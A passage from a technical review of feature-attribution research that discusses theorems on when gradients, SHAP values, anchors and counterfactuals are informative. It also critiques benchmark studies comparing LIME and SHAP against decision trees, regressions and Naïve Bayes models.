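| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of bounded depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

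An earlier version of the paper used a stricter definition, under which an explanation had to reduce the remaining models' ability to fit random labels. Any explanation that meets the stricter definition also meets the new one, so the revision strengthened the negative results.

### Gradients and wiggles

The function f(x) = x + 0.001·sin(5000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, so its graph would look like a straight line with slope 1. But its gradient is 1 + 5·cos(5000x), which swings between −4 and 6, so the gradient at a single input doesn't show the overall trend.

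The proof for wiggly functions patches f into another model. It starts with any permitted model g that has the right prediction at x₀, and any sample of other inputs. Inside a ball around x₀ that contains none of the sampled inputs, the proof replaces g with f and joins the two smoothly. The patched model has f's gradient at x₀ and g's outputs on the sample. If the ball is small enough, the patched model also stays within the permitted distance of a straight line. The gradient therefore excludes none of the outputs that g could produce on the sample.

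Bounding the gradient's rate of change prevents this, whereas bounding only the gradient does not, because a bounded gradient can still change arbitrarily fast. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then at distance t from x₀ the output differs from the linear prediction by at most βt²/2. Suppose a model has one feature, a gradient of 2 and β = 1. Raising the feature by 0.1 then raises the output by 0.2, give or take 0.005, and any increase smaller than 4 raises the output. If β is 100, the recipient can be sure that the output will rise only if the increase is smaller than 0.04. The gradient counts as informative in both cases, but when β is 100 it is nearly useless if people typically differ by 1 on that feature. Günther and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much information an explanation carries.

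The wiggles distort the plain gradient more than they distort methods that sample a wider neighbourhood. On the function above, SmoothGrad with noise of width 0.1 would average the wiggles away and return a slope of about 1. A recipient who knows that the function is close to a line can use that slope to narrow down the model's possible outputs far from x₀.

### SHAP and the depth of trees

Subtracting the SHAP values from the prediction gives the model's average output. For a simple model, this average can reveal the output for other inputs. Suppose a model has one feature and gives one output for the lower half of the data and another for the upper half. If its prediction for a low input is 0.2 and the SHAP value is −0.3, the average is 0.5 and the output for high inputs must be 0.8. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for any number of features when the model is constant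 on each cell of a known grid.

Deep trees are flexible enough to avoid this constraint. The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. When features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A sufficiently deep tree can therefore give any output in a tiny leaf around each sampled input and still match f on every input that shares a value with x₀. Adjusting the output in one more region restores the average. The new tree then has the same SHAP values as f at x₀ and whatever outputs we chose for the sample.

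A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, which is 8 at depth 3 and more than a million at depth 20. A large enough sample can use all of them and leave none for correcting the average, so a depth limit makes SHAP informative.

Every real tree has a finite depth, so the negative result applies to a recipient who knows no limit on that depth. Once the recipient knows a limit, even a very large one, SHAP is informative by definition. A forest of shallow trees can still have a high overall limit, because 100 trees of depth 3 can be equivalent to a single tree of depth 300.

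SHAP values can be uninformative even when they are exactly right. An additive model f is a sum of functions gⱼ(xⱼ), each of one feature, and the SHAP value of feature j is exactly that feature's contribution, gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ. But if each gⱼ can be a tree of unlimited depth, knowing that an age of 41.3 contributed 0.2 does not limit what an age of 41.4 could contribute.

This argument relies on continuous features. Suppose instead that xⱼ is binary and equals 1 for half of the people. A SHAP value of 0.2 for someone with xⱼ = 1 then means that gⱼ(1) − gⱼ(0) = 0.4, so we know how the feature affects everybody. In many real tables, which contain categories or rounded numbers, other people share feature values with the person whose prediction we are explaining, so the proof does not directly apply to these tables.

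### Features that always coincide

Correlation between features can make SHAP values uninformative even for very simple models. Suppose two features are each either low or high and always match in the data, with (low, low) and (high, high) equally common. The following three models make identical predictions on all real data.

| Model | (low, low) | (high, high) | (high, low) | (low, high) | SHAP values at (high, high) |
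|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x₁ only | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | (1, 0) |
| Uses x₂ only | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Averages both | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The SHAP values differ because computing the interventional average involves running the models on the mixed inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that when two features always coincide, interventional SHAP is uninformative for functions on a grid of any size, as long as the recipient already knows the average output. Otherwise, the SHAP values would at least reveal that average. In the proof, they change the outputs on inputs that never occur until the SHAP values match, which leaves every real prediction unchanged.

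The SHAP values in the table are faithful, since they correctly show which feature each model uses. They would help someone who wanted to know whether a model uses a particular feature, or who expected that one feature would no longer determine the other in future data. They do not help predict what the model will do on data like the present data. The conditional average would not help either. It gives (0.5, 0.5) for all three models because each feature determines the other, and these values can be calculated from the prediction and the average alone.

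Coinciding features also cause problems when someone retrains a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if equally good models rank the features differently, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable across the models, and complete (ordering every pair of features). A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first model in the table and x₂ first for the second, but a stable ranking must give both models the same order. The proof applies to any type of model and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean. Allowing ties would avoid the contradiction, but the ranking would no longer be complete. The theorem does not rule out a ranking that is faithful to one fixed model.

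### Anchors, counterfactuals and certainty

An anchor with a precision of 95 per cent can be uninformative about a deep tree, even though it describes a region where the model nearly always gives the same label. The tree can put the exceptions anywhere in the region and make each one as small as necessary. So for any sample, some tree with the same anchor and the same precision gives every sampled input the opposite label. An anchor with a precision of 100 per cent has no exceptions, so it is informative for trees of any depth.

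The negative result depends on choosing the tree after seeing the sample. For a fixed tree, an input drawn at random from the anchor's region gets the same label with probability 0.95, however deep the tree is. The chance that ten such inputs all get the opposite label is about one in ten trillion. This is useful knowledge in the ordinary sense, but it does not meet the definition, which covers only what the recipient can rule out with certainty.

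The same reservation applies to SHAP. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the SHAP values show that the average output is 0.9, then at most a tenth of inputs can have a negative output. Calling these explanations "uninformative" is therefore misleading, because they can still carry statistical information. Günther and colleagues suggest extending the framework to conclusions that hold with high probability. This objection applies less to the gradient result, because the gradient at one point does not determine an average over any region.

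An ordinary counterfactual identifies one input whose label differs from that of x₀, and a complex model may behave differently an arbitrarily small distance away from that input. If the counterfactual is the nearest such input, every closer input must share the label of x₀, so the recipient learns the label throughout a ball around x₀. In practice, programs search for counterfactuals with heuristics that do not guarantee finding the nearest one. A limit on how fast the model's score can change also helps, provided the recipient learns the score at the counterfactual. If that score is 0.3, labels change at a score of 0, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, then every input within 0.15 of the counterfactual shares its label.

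Günther and colleagues prove that gradients, SHAP values and counterfactuals remain uninformative for the same complex classes after any finite number of explanations. Imperfect anchors also remain uninformative unless they overlap, in which case two of them may combine into a perfect one. These results are relevant to the common practice of averaging SHAP values over many inputs to describe a whole model. But they too concern only what can be concluded with certainty, and an average over many randomly chosen inputs can support a statistical conclusion.

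### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation supports any conclusion about other predictions. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, some popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at answering specific questions, such as whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly.

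The result covers methods that are complete and linear. Here, a method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline or average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are the main examples.

Two models with one feature show the problem. Let x be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and consider the prediction at x = 0.75. The first model is f(x) = x. The second is g(x) = 3x − 0.5 up to x = 0.5 and 1.5 − x after that. Both models output 0.75 there and 0.5 on average, so x has a SHAP value of 0.25 in both. But a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

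No rule that uses only the SHAP value can distinguish these models. Suppose a rule answers "the output will rise" with probability q when the SHAP value is 0.25. It is right with probability q on the first model and 1 − q on the second, so the two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a guess that ignored the SHAP value. The theorem states this in terms of sensitivity, the chance of answering correctly when the behaviour is present, and specificity, the chance of answering correctly when it is absent. Across a rich enough class of models, the worst-case sensitivity and the worst-case specificity of any such rule add up to at most 1.

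The proof generalises the example. It essentially needs two assumptions. The first is that the average or baseline depends on inputs outside the neighbourhood. The second is that the model class is rich enough to include models that behave differently inside the neighbourhood and compensate for the difference outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption. For example, a very small network can produce g, because g has only one bend.

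Smooth functions can produce misleading attributions in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues consider polynomials of the form axⁿ − x. With a = 0.5 and n = 4, the output is 0 at x = 0 and −0.5 at x = 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 therefore gives x an attribution of −0.5 at x = 1, which suggests that increasing x lowers the output. But the gradient there is 4 · 0.5 − 1 = 1, so a small increase in x raises the output.

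The gradient gives the correct answer in both examples. This is consistent with the Tübingen results, because f and g are straight lines near the chosen input and the polynomial curves gently. If the functions had tiny wiggles, the gradient could be wrong too. The examples show that the theorem is partly about using a contribution to answer a question about sensitivity. For both models, SHAP correctly explains why the prediction is 0.25 above average.

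The mismatch still matters because people use attributions to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to algorithmic recourse, where a person wants to know what to change to get a better decision, and to detecting spurious features, which a model should not rely on. Both tasks require knowing what the model would do with a different input.

They propose instead running the model on different inputs and looking at the outputs, and they argue that this can outperform many attribution methods once the question is clear. This need not take many queries. If one in twenty inputs in a neighbourhood shows the behaviour of interest, 100 random queries will miss it only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Rarer behaviour takes more queries to find, and the user must specify the neighbourhood in advance.

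### How large an accurate explanation must be

The theorems so far limit particular types of explanation. Rao (2025) proves a limit for any explanation that is a function imitating the model. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. An explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

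This theorem is weak on its own because it does not establish how many inputs are affected or how large the errors are. An explanation could be wrong about only one input in a billion. Rao therefore also bounds the complexity an explanation needs when small errors are acceptable and the model's output cannot change too fast. The required complexity grows exponentially with the number of features.

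A lookup table shows why. Suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the output changes by at most 0.1 when no feature moves by more than 0.1. A table can then match the model to within 0.1 everywhere if we divide each feature into five equal intervals and record the output at the centre of every cell. This takes 25 cells for two features and nearly 10 million for ten. Some models have much shorter descriptions, such as a linear formula, but in general this is not possible.

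Local explanations avoid most of this problem. Within a single cell, one number is accurate to within 0.1, no matter how many features there are. Rao proves more generally that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and remain accurate in the region they cover. This supports using local explanations, but only if the recipient knows how large the region is.

### Reporting stability with the explanation

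Günther and colleagues propose that developers supply that missing information. A developer could disclose a property of the model, such as the maximum depth of a tree or a limit on how fast the model's output changes. Alternatively, the developer could report how stable the explanation is near x₀, by giving a radius r and a rate δ such that the explanations of any two inputs within r of x₀ are guaranteed to differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs.

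With this addition, gradients are informative for all functions with bounded gradients, including wiggly ones. Suppose a model has one feature, a gradient of 2, r = 0.5 and δ = 1. The recipient then knows that raising the feature by 0.5 will raise the output by between 0.875 and 1.125. For a model with rapid wiggles, an accurate report would have a tiny r or a huge δ, so the recipient would know not to extrapolate.

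This guarantee is hard to establish. Comparing explanations at a sample of nearby inputs can reveal instability, but it cannot rule out wiggles between those inputs. A strict guarantee requires knowledge of the model's structure, which an outside auditor may not have. Günther and colleagues also regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They accept uninformative explanations as heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, but they are concerned with high-risk uses, where people need conclusions they can rely on.

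When no guarantee is available, an estimate of uncertainty may help. In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) base such an estimate on the shape of the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. They imagine two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake and the same diagnosis. If the boundary near them is jagged, the gradient may rank cholesterol first for one patient and sodium first for the other. Smoothing the boundary makes the two explanations more alike.

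Hill and colleagues measure the complexity of the boundary by the length of the shortest path along it between two points on it. For points 2 units apart, the path has length 2 if the boundary is straight and 3.14 if it is a semicircle joining them. The similarity of the two points is exp(−λ · path length), which for λ = 1 is 0.135 on the straight boundary and 0.043 on the semicircle. For inputs away from the boundary, the method averages this similarity over boundary points, giving more weight to nearby ones. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from similar cases, then estimates how uncertain each explanation is. When nearby inputs count as less similar, their explanations provide less evidence about one another, so the estimated uncertainty rises.

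Hill and colleagues prove that bending part of a piecewise linear boundary lowers their measure of similarity for every pair of inputs. This does not prove that explanations become less faithful. Their method is built on the plausible assumption that a complex boundary makes an explanation uncertain.

They tested the method on Kernel SHAP explanations of models simplified with regularisation, which penalises complexity during training. For boosted trees on the German Credit data on loan applicants, the average uncertainty fell from 2.665 without the penalty to 0.250 with the strongest one. On the Census data it fell only from 1.573 to 1.158. For a four-layer network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, it fell from 0.236 to 0.078, but for a larger network trained on the CIFAR10 photographs it barely changed, from 0.029 to 0.028.

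These declines mainly confirm that the measure responds to complexity as its designers intended. BayesLIME, a rival method, provides more independent evidence because it estimates the uncertainty of a LIME explanation without using the decision boundary. On MNIST its estimate fell from 2.452 to 0.737 as the penalty increased, whereas on Census it stayed close to 0.1. Hill and colleagues suggest that regularising the networks made their explanations more stable overall. Neither method measures the error of an explanation directly, which would require a model whose correct attributions are known.

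## Tests against transparent models whose reasoning can be read off

Researchers can treat a transparent model, such as a small decision tree or a linear regression, as a black box, explain its predictions with LIME or SHAP, and compare the explanations with the model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way in 2016 by training text classifiers that relied on a limited number of words and measuring how many of those words LIME found. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists other transparent models that researchers have used since, including linear regressions, additive models and small neural networks with weights set by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025), a software package for testing explanation methods, includes handcrafted models of this kind.

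*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) argues that other tests leave it unclear whether the explanation or the model is to blame for a bad score. Suppose a researcher removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and the prediction barely changes. The explanation may be wrong, or the model's output may be erratic because the altered input is unusual. With a transparent model, the researcher can read the correct answer off the model itself, so a mismatch counts against the explanation. This holds only if the researcher reads that answer correctly, which is the main difficulty.

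### Scoring an explanation against a decision path

Two studies led by Mythreyi Velmurugan at Queensland University of Technology rely on this kind of test. One of their decision trees predicts diabetes. It gives one patient a positive result because her glucose level is below 127.5 and she has had more than five pregnancies. The "true features" for this prediction are those on the decision path, glucose and pregnancies.

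LIME and SHAP give every feature a number, so the researcher must also decide how many of the highest-ranked features to count as the explanation. Two scores then compare the sets:

recall = (true features that the explanation includes) / (all true features)

precision = (true features that the explanation includes) / (all features in the explanation)

If the explanation consists of glucose, age, insulin and body mass index, its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1/4. Recall measures completeness, and precision measures how well the explanation leaves out irrelevant features. Adding features to an explanation never lowers its recall but usually lowers its precision. A rank correlation needs no cut-off because it compares the order of all the features. It is 1 if the model and the explanation rank them identically, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

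Two decision trees can make the same decisions by different paths, so a decision path is not always the only correct explanation. Suppose a bank approves anyone with high income or high savings. One tree checks income first and approves immediately if it is high, while an equivalent tree does the same with savings. For an applicant with both, the first tree's path contains only income and the second's contains only savings. If half of all applicants have high income and half have high savings, independently, this applicant's SHAP values are 0.125 for each feature in both trees. A test based on paths would count one of the two features as a mistake, because SHAP describes how the output depends on the features rather than the steps the tree took.

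### LIME and SHAP on six decision trees

*Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) found neither LIME nor SHAP clearly superior. In the first of the study's three phases, Velmurugan and colleagues trained a decision tree on each of six public datasets, three for classification and three for predicting a number. They explained each prediction ten times with LIME and ten times with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP, and averaged each method's results because LIME's random sampling makes its explanations vary.

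For recall, they took as many top features as there were steps in the tree's longest path, or two-thirds of the features if the path was too long for that. For precision, they took only the features in the top quartile of the explanation's weights.

| Dataset | Features | LIME recall | SHAP recall | LIME precision | SHAP precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
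| Bike Sharing | 12 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boston House Pricing | 13 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Student Results | 58 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Adult Income | 104 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

LIME and SHAP differed most clearly in recall on the two datasets with the most features, where LIME missed about a fifth to a quarter of the true features and SHAP missed almost none. Velmurugan and colleagues attribute this to LIME's samples being spread more thinly when there are more features.

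High recall is easier to achieve on some datasets than others, because picking n of d features at random gives an expected recall of n/d. On Diabetes, the longest path had five steps, so five random features out of eight would score 0.63 on average. On Adult Income, it had 17 steps, and 17 random features out of 104 would score only 0.16. LIME's 0.76 on Adult Income is therefore further above chance than its 1.00 on Diabetes. On Boston House Pricing and Bike Sharing, where the two-thirds rule applied, chance gives about 0.67, so scores of 0.80 to 0.88 are modest.

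The different cut-offs also obscure SHAP's consistent lead over LIME. In their second phase, Velmurugan and colleagues calculated precision and recall from a single set of features, using the cut-off that worked best for each method and dataset, and combined the two scores into F1, their harmonic mean. SHAP had the higher F1 on all six datasets, by between 0.01 and 0.18. (The printed F1 for SHAP on Breast Cancer, 0.75, must be a mistake, since it is higher than both the precision and the recall. The correct value is 0.65, against LIME's 0.64.) SHAP's lead on these trees is unsurprising, because TreeSHAP uses the structure of the tree, while LIME uses only its outputs.

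### From single trees to boosted trees

A method that explains a small tree faithfully may not do so for a more complex model. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues raised this concern in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020), which examined explanations of models that predict how business processes will end. They altered the inputs of the complex models instead of testing on transparent ones. Their 2021 study combined the two approaches by using the decision trees to choose the settings of a perturbation test, then applying the test to XGBoost models. These models add up the outputs of 100 trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

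The test needs a range of values for each important feature within which the explanation should still hold. LIME provides such a range, for example "glucose between 100 and 117". SHAP provides only a number, so the researchers constructed a range themselves. For classification, they took the feature values whose SHAP values were within 50 per cent of the SHAP value in the explanation. They then replaced the important features with random values and measured the relative change in the predicted probability.

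Explanation-supporting fidelity is 1 minus the average change in the predicted probability when the new values are inside the range, and explanation-contrary fidelity is the average change when they are just outside it. If the original probability is 0.8 and values inside the range change it to 0.76, a change of 5 per cent, the supporting score is 0.95. If values just outside the range change it to 0.4, a change of 50 per cent, the contrary score is 0.5. Ideally both scores are high, which means the prediction is stable inside the range and changes sharply at its edge.

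| Dataset and model | LIME supporting | SHAP supporting | LIME contrary | SHAP contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, tree | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes, XGBoost | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Breast Cancer, tree | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Breast Cancer, XGBoost | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Adult Income, tree | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Adult Income, XGBoost | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

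SHAP's contrary score fell on all three datasets after the switch to XGBoost, with the largest drop on Breast Cancer, from 0.67 to 0.01. Velmurugan and colleagues conclude that the more complex model weakened the boundaries implied by an explanation. LIME had the higher contrary score on all three XGBoost models, while SHAP had the higher supporting score.

This does not show that SHAP's attributions became less accurate, because TreeSHAP calculates exact values for both single and boosted trees. The test also relies on the researchers' assumption that feature values with dissimilar SHAP values should produce a clearly different prediction. That assumption suits a single tree better, because crossing one split can lead straight to a leaf with the opposite label. In an ensemble of 100 trees, crossing a split may change only one small term in a long sum.

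LIME's contrary scores are also less impressive than they look. Its score of 0.37 for the Adult Income XGBoost model means that values outside the range changed the prediction by 37 per cent on average. But values inside the range changed it by 33 per cent, so the range made little difference. SHAP's ranges did better on the same model, with changes of 12 per cent outside and 2 per cent inside. On Diabetes, LIME's ranges did better, with changes of 50 per cent outside and 19 per cent inside, compared with 12 and 10 per cent for SHAP.

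On the three datasets that involve predicting a number, every supporting score was exactly 1 and every contrary score exactly 0, for both methods and both types of model. This means the predictions never changed. Velmurugan and colleagues think the perturbations were probably too small to move an input to another leaf. That is a little hard to believe for the house-price tree, which had 344 leaves for 354 training cases, so its leaves must have covered small regions. A fault in the code would produce the same scores. Either way, the regression results cannot show whether LIME or SHAP is more faithful.

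### What the 2021 study can show about complexity

Velmurugan and colleagues concluded that the complexity of the model and of the data both affect fidelity, but their design cannot separate the two effects. Each dataset had one decision tree and one XGBoost model, so changing the dataset always changed the model too. They saw little effect of model complexity on precision and recall in the first phase, so their evidence for such an effect comes mostly from the perturbation test on three classification datasets.

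XGBoost is also not more complex than a single tree in every sense. The Adult Income ensemble had 100 splits across 100 trees, an average of one split each. A tree with one split uses one feature, so a sum of such trees contains no interactions between features. The single tree for the same data had 54 splits and paths of up to 17 steps. The ensemble was probably the simpler model in terms of interactions, yet SHAP's contrary score fell from 0.41 to 0.12.

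The printed tree sizes also contain a mistake. The table of models lists 3,516 leaves for the Student Results tree, which is impossible with 454 training cases because every leaf needs at least one. It lists only 25 leaves for the Bike Sharing tree, although the text describes that tree as one of the most complex. The two rows were probably swapped. Finally, all twelve models consist of trees, so the study provides no evidence about linear models or neural networks. It also uses the tree-specific version of SHAP throughout, which gives SHAP an advantage.

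### Fourteen datasets and three more kinds of model

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Through the looking glass*, addressed some of these limits. They trained 35 transparent models on 14 datasets, seven for classification and seven for predicting a number. The models were 14 decision trees, seven linear regressions, seven logistic regressions and seven Naïve Bayes classifiers. A Naïve Bayes classifier estimates how likely each feature value is within each class, then multiplies these likelihoods as if the features were independent.

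They also added two explanation methods. LINDA-BN fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilistic dependencies, to the model's behaviour near the input. ACV uses a random forest trained to imitate the whole model to look for the smallest set of features that, if held fixed, would probably preserve the prediction.

For trees, the true features were again those on the decision path. For linear and logistic regression, they were the features with the largest coefficients, ignoring sign, and for Naïve Bayes, those whose likelihoods differed most between the two classes. "Largest" meant within the top 5 per cent of the range, so if the coefficients are 10, 9.7, 5 and 0, the cut-off is 9.5 and two features qualify. The researchers applied the same rule to LIME, SHAP and LINDA-BN, after averaging five explanations per prediction. They tried ten cut-offs and chose 5 per cent because it most often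 gave the closest match between model and explanation.

The figures below are the published precision scores averaged over the datasets. LINDA-BN works only for classification, so its average for trees covers seven models.

| Type of model | LIME | SHAP | LINDA-BN | ACV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Linear regression | 0.77 | 0.47 | – | 0.12 |
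| Naïve Bayes | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Individual results differ much more. For the Naïve Bayes model of the COMPAS reoffending data, LIME's precision was 0.06 and SHAP's was 0.82. For the linear regression on Student Results, LIME scored 1.00 and SHAP 0.08.

Velmurugan and colleagues concluded that no method is the most faithful, even for a single type of model. But their precision scores for LIME and SHAP are fairly consistent within each type. SHAP matched or beat LIME on 13 of the 14 trees and six of the seven Naïve Bayes models, and LIME matched or beat SHAP on all 14 linear and logistic regressions. The rank correlations support the conclusion better. SHAP ranked the features more accurately on every tree, but on the linear and logistic regressions LIME was more accurate on eight and SHAP on six.

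LINDA-BN and ACV did poorly partly because neither was built to rank features. LINDA-BN often had high recall, but only because it gave so many features similar scores. On the Mushroom tree, its recall was 1.00 and its precision 0.05. It alters the input only slightly, and if the prediction never changes within that small region, no feature stands out. ACV returns nothing when no set of features meets its threshold, and the researchers scored those cases as failures. They had tuned ACV's random forest until it reproduced the models' predictions fairly accurately (external fidelity), but its explanations still missed most of the features that the models relied on (internal fidelity).

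### Why LIME and SHAP change places

In a linear model, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average, so a feature with a large coefficient can still get a small SHAP value. The Student Results data contain many categories, each turned into a column that is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the largest coefficient is 5 and belongs to a category that covers 2 per cent of students. For a student outside that category, the SHAP value is 5 × (0 − 0.02) = −0.1. If another feature has a coefficient of 1, a value of 0.9 and an average of 0.5, its SHAP value is 1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.4. SHAP ranks the second feature higher, and a test that treats the feature with the largest coefficient as the correct top feature counts this as an error.

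When LIME explains a linear regression, it fits one linear model to another, so it can recover the coefficients. Switching a 0/1 feature changes the prediction by the full coefficient, whichever value the feature starts from. LIME scored 1.00 on the linear regressions for Facebook and Solar Flare, whose features are all categorical, but only 0.40 on Real Estate and 0.43 on Wine Quality, whose features are all continuous. The drop is probably due to LIME's binning of continuous features, which makes each weight reflect how one bin compares with the others rather than the coefficient.

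Naïve Bayes models cause a different problem for LIME. If middle values of a feature are typical of one class and both extremes are typical of the other, the predicted probability of the first class rises and then falls as the feature increases. The straight line that LIME fits to this curve may be almost flat, giving the feature little weight even if it decides the prediction. SHAP averages differences in output and does not require a linear relationship.

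Velmurugan and colleagues give this as the main reason for LIME's poor results on Naïve Bayes, and they say that its precision was generally poorest on Breast Cancer and Diabetes, which have only continuous features. But in their own table, LIME scored higher on those two datasets (0.41 and 0.64) than on Adult Income (0.15), COMPAS (0.06) or Mushroom (0.06). Every feature in the Mushroom data is categorical, and a column that contains only 0s and 1s cannot have a curved effect by itself, because a straight line passes through any two points. Something else must be contributing, perhaps the way Naïve Bayes multiplies likelihoods, which makes the effect of one feature on the probability depend on the others.

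The correct answers for Naïve Bayes are also doubtful. The researchers scored each feature by the difference between its likelihoods under the two classes, but the model multiplies likelihoods, so its prediction depends on their ratio. Likelihoods of continuous values can exceed 1, so suppose one feature has likelihoods of 10 and 9, and another has 0.5 and 0.01. The first has a difference of 1 and a ratio of about 1.1, while the second has a difference of 0.49 and a ratio of 50. The test ranks the first feature higher, although the second has far more influence on the prediction.

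### Whether coefficients are a fair yardstick for SHAP

SHAP's low scores on linear models come from the same mismatch as in the two-feature example, where the gradient and SHAP gave different but correct rankings of the features. Velmurugan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that SHAP values do not measure a feature's importance to the model, but they still list linear and logistic regression among SHAP's weaknesses. The low scores would matter to someone who wanted a model's coefficients and mistook SHAP values for them, but they are not evidence that SHAP calculated anything wrongly.

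Several other researchers reject the coefficient as a standard for judging SHAP. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes SHAP as measuring a function's height rather than its slope, and calls gradient-like tests of SHAP ill-posed. Akhavan Rahnama objects that coefficients are the same for every prediction and so cannot be the right answer for explanations that should differ between predictions.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compared explanations with the true contributions to a model's output. They trained additive models on real data. The output of such a model is a sum of separate terms, and each term's value for a given input is its true contribution. To put all the explanations in the same units, they multiplied each LIME coefficient by the feature's value and added back the average contribution that SHAP subtracts.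 They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if the explanation and the true contributions point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

SHAP did best on every dataset and model. On three tabular datasets (Boston housing, COMPAS and credit applications), its error was never above 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. On a convolutional network trained on small images of handwritten digits, SHAP's error was 0.05 and LIME's was 0.25. Here SHAP almost perfectly explained models that sum one-feature terms, a kind that Velmurugan and colleagues had found hard for it.

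But testing against true contributions favours SHAP, much as testing against coefficients favours LIME. When every term in the model uses only one feature, a feature's SHAP value plus its average contribution equals its true contribution, apart from sampling error. LIME has no such guarantee. For the term x² at x = 1, LIME could correctly report the local slope of 2 and still fail the test, because the true contribution is 1.

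The same reasoning explains why SHAPR did worse than ordinary SHAP in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, with an error of 0.11 against 0.001 on one of the Boston models. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features, and they had expected it to be more accurate. It estimates the conditional average, which gives a feature credit for the information it carries about other features. The true contributions in this test include no such credit, so even a perfect SHAPR explanation would differ from them when features are correlated.

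### A test on log odds

In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) had found a way to read each feature's contribution off a classifier. In logistic regression and Naïve Bayes, the logarithm of the odds is a sum of terms for individual features, although the probability is not. Each feature's term in logistic regression is its coefficient times its value. In Naïve Bayes, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods, which avoids the problem with differences described above. They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI) to the log odds of models trained on 20 datasets. LPI replaces one feature with values from other rows of the data and records the average change in output.

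| Average rank correlation | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Naïve Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

These results conflict with those of Velmurugan and colleagues (2023). LIME was no worse on Naïve Bayes than on logistic regression, and it beat SHAP on both. On Adult Income with Naïve Bayes, its rank correlation was 0.72 against SHAP's 0.40, whereas the 2023 study reported 0.48 for LIME and 0.67 for SHAP. The studies used different true scores, outputs, rank correlations and versions of SHAP, so it is impossible to say which difference reversed the order. Explaining log odds should help LIME, though, because in these models log odds are a sum of one-feature functions and probabilities are not. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that for such a sum, the weight LIME gives a feature depends only on that feature's own function, and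 is zero if the model ignores the feature.

Part of SHAP's low score again comes from the benchmark, which is each feature's coefficient times its value. SHAP measures each contribution relative to the average, and the benchmark does not. The two agree for the continuous features, which the researchers had rescaled to average 0, but not for 0/1 columns. When the value is 0, the benchmark score is 0, while the SHAP score is minus the coefficient times the share of people in the category. For logistic regression, SHAP's correlation with the benchmark was between 0.79 and 0.86 on the Pima Indians diabetes, Breast Cancer and Iris datasets, where all features are continuous, but −0.30 on an insurance dataset. The difference in baseline probably does not explain every low score.

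Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues could not explain why LPI did so well, since it does not try to divide the prediction among the features. On these models, however, it does. If the log odds are a sum of one-feature terms, replacing one feature with values from other rows changes the output, on average, by the mean of that feature's term minus the term's current value, which is the SHAP value with the opposite sign. The researchers ranked features by absolute size, so for a two-class model LPI and exact SHAP should tie if they use the same background data. The gap of 0.15 or more between them must therefore come from how the researchers estimated the SHAP values or which background data they used, not from how the methods are defined.

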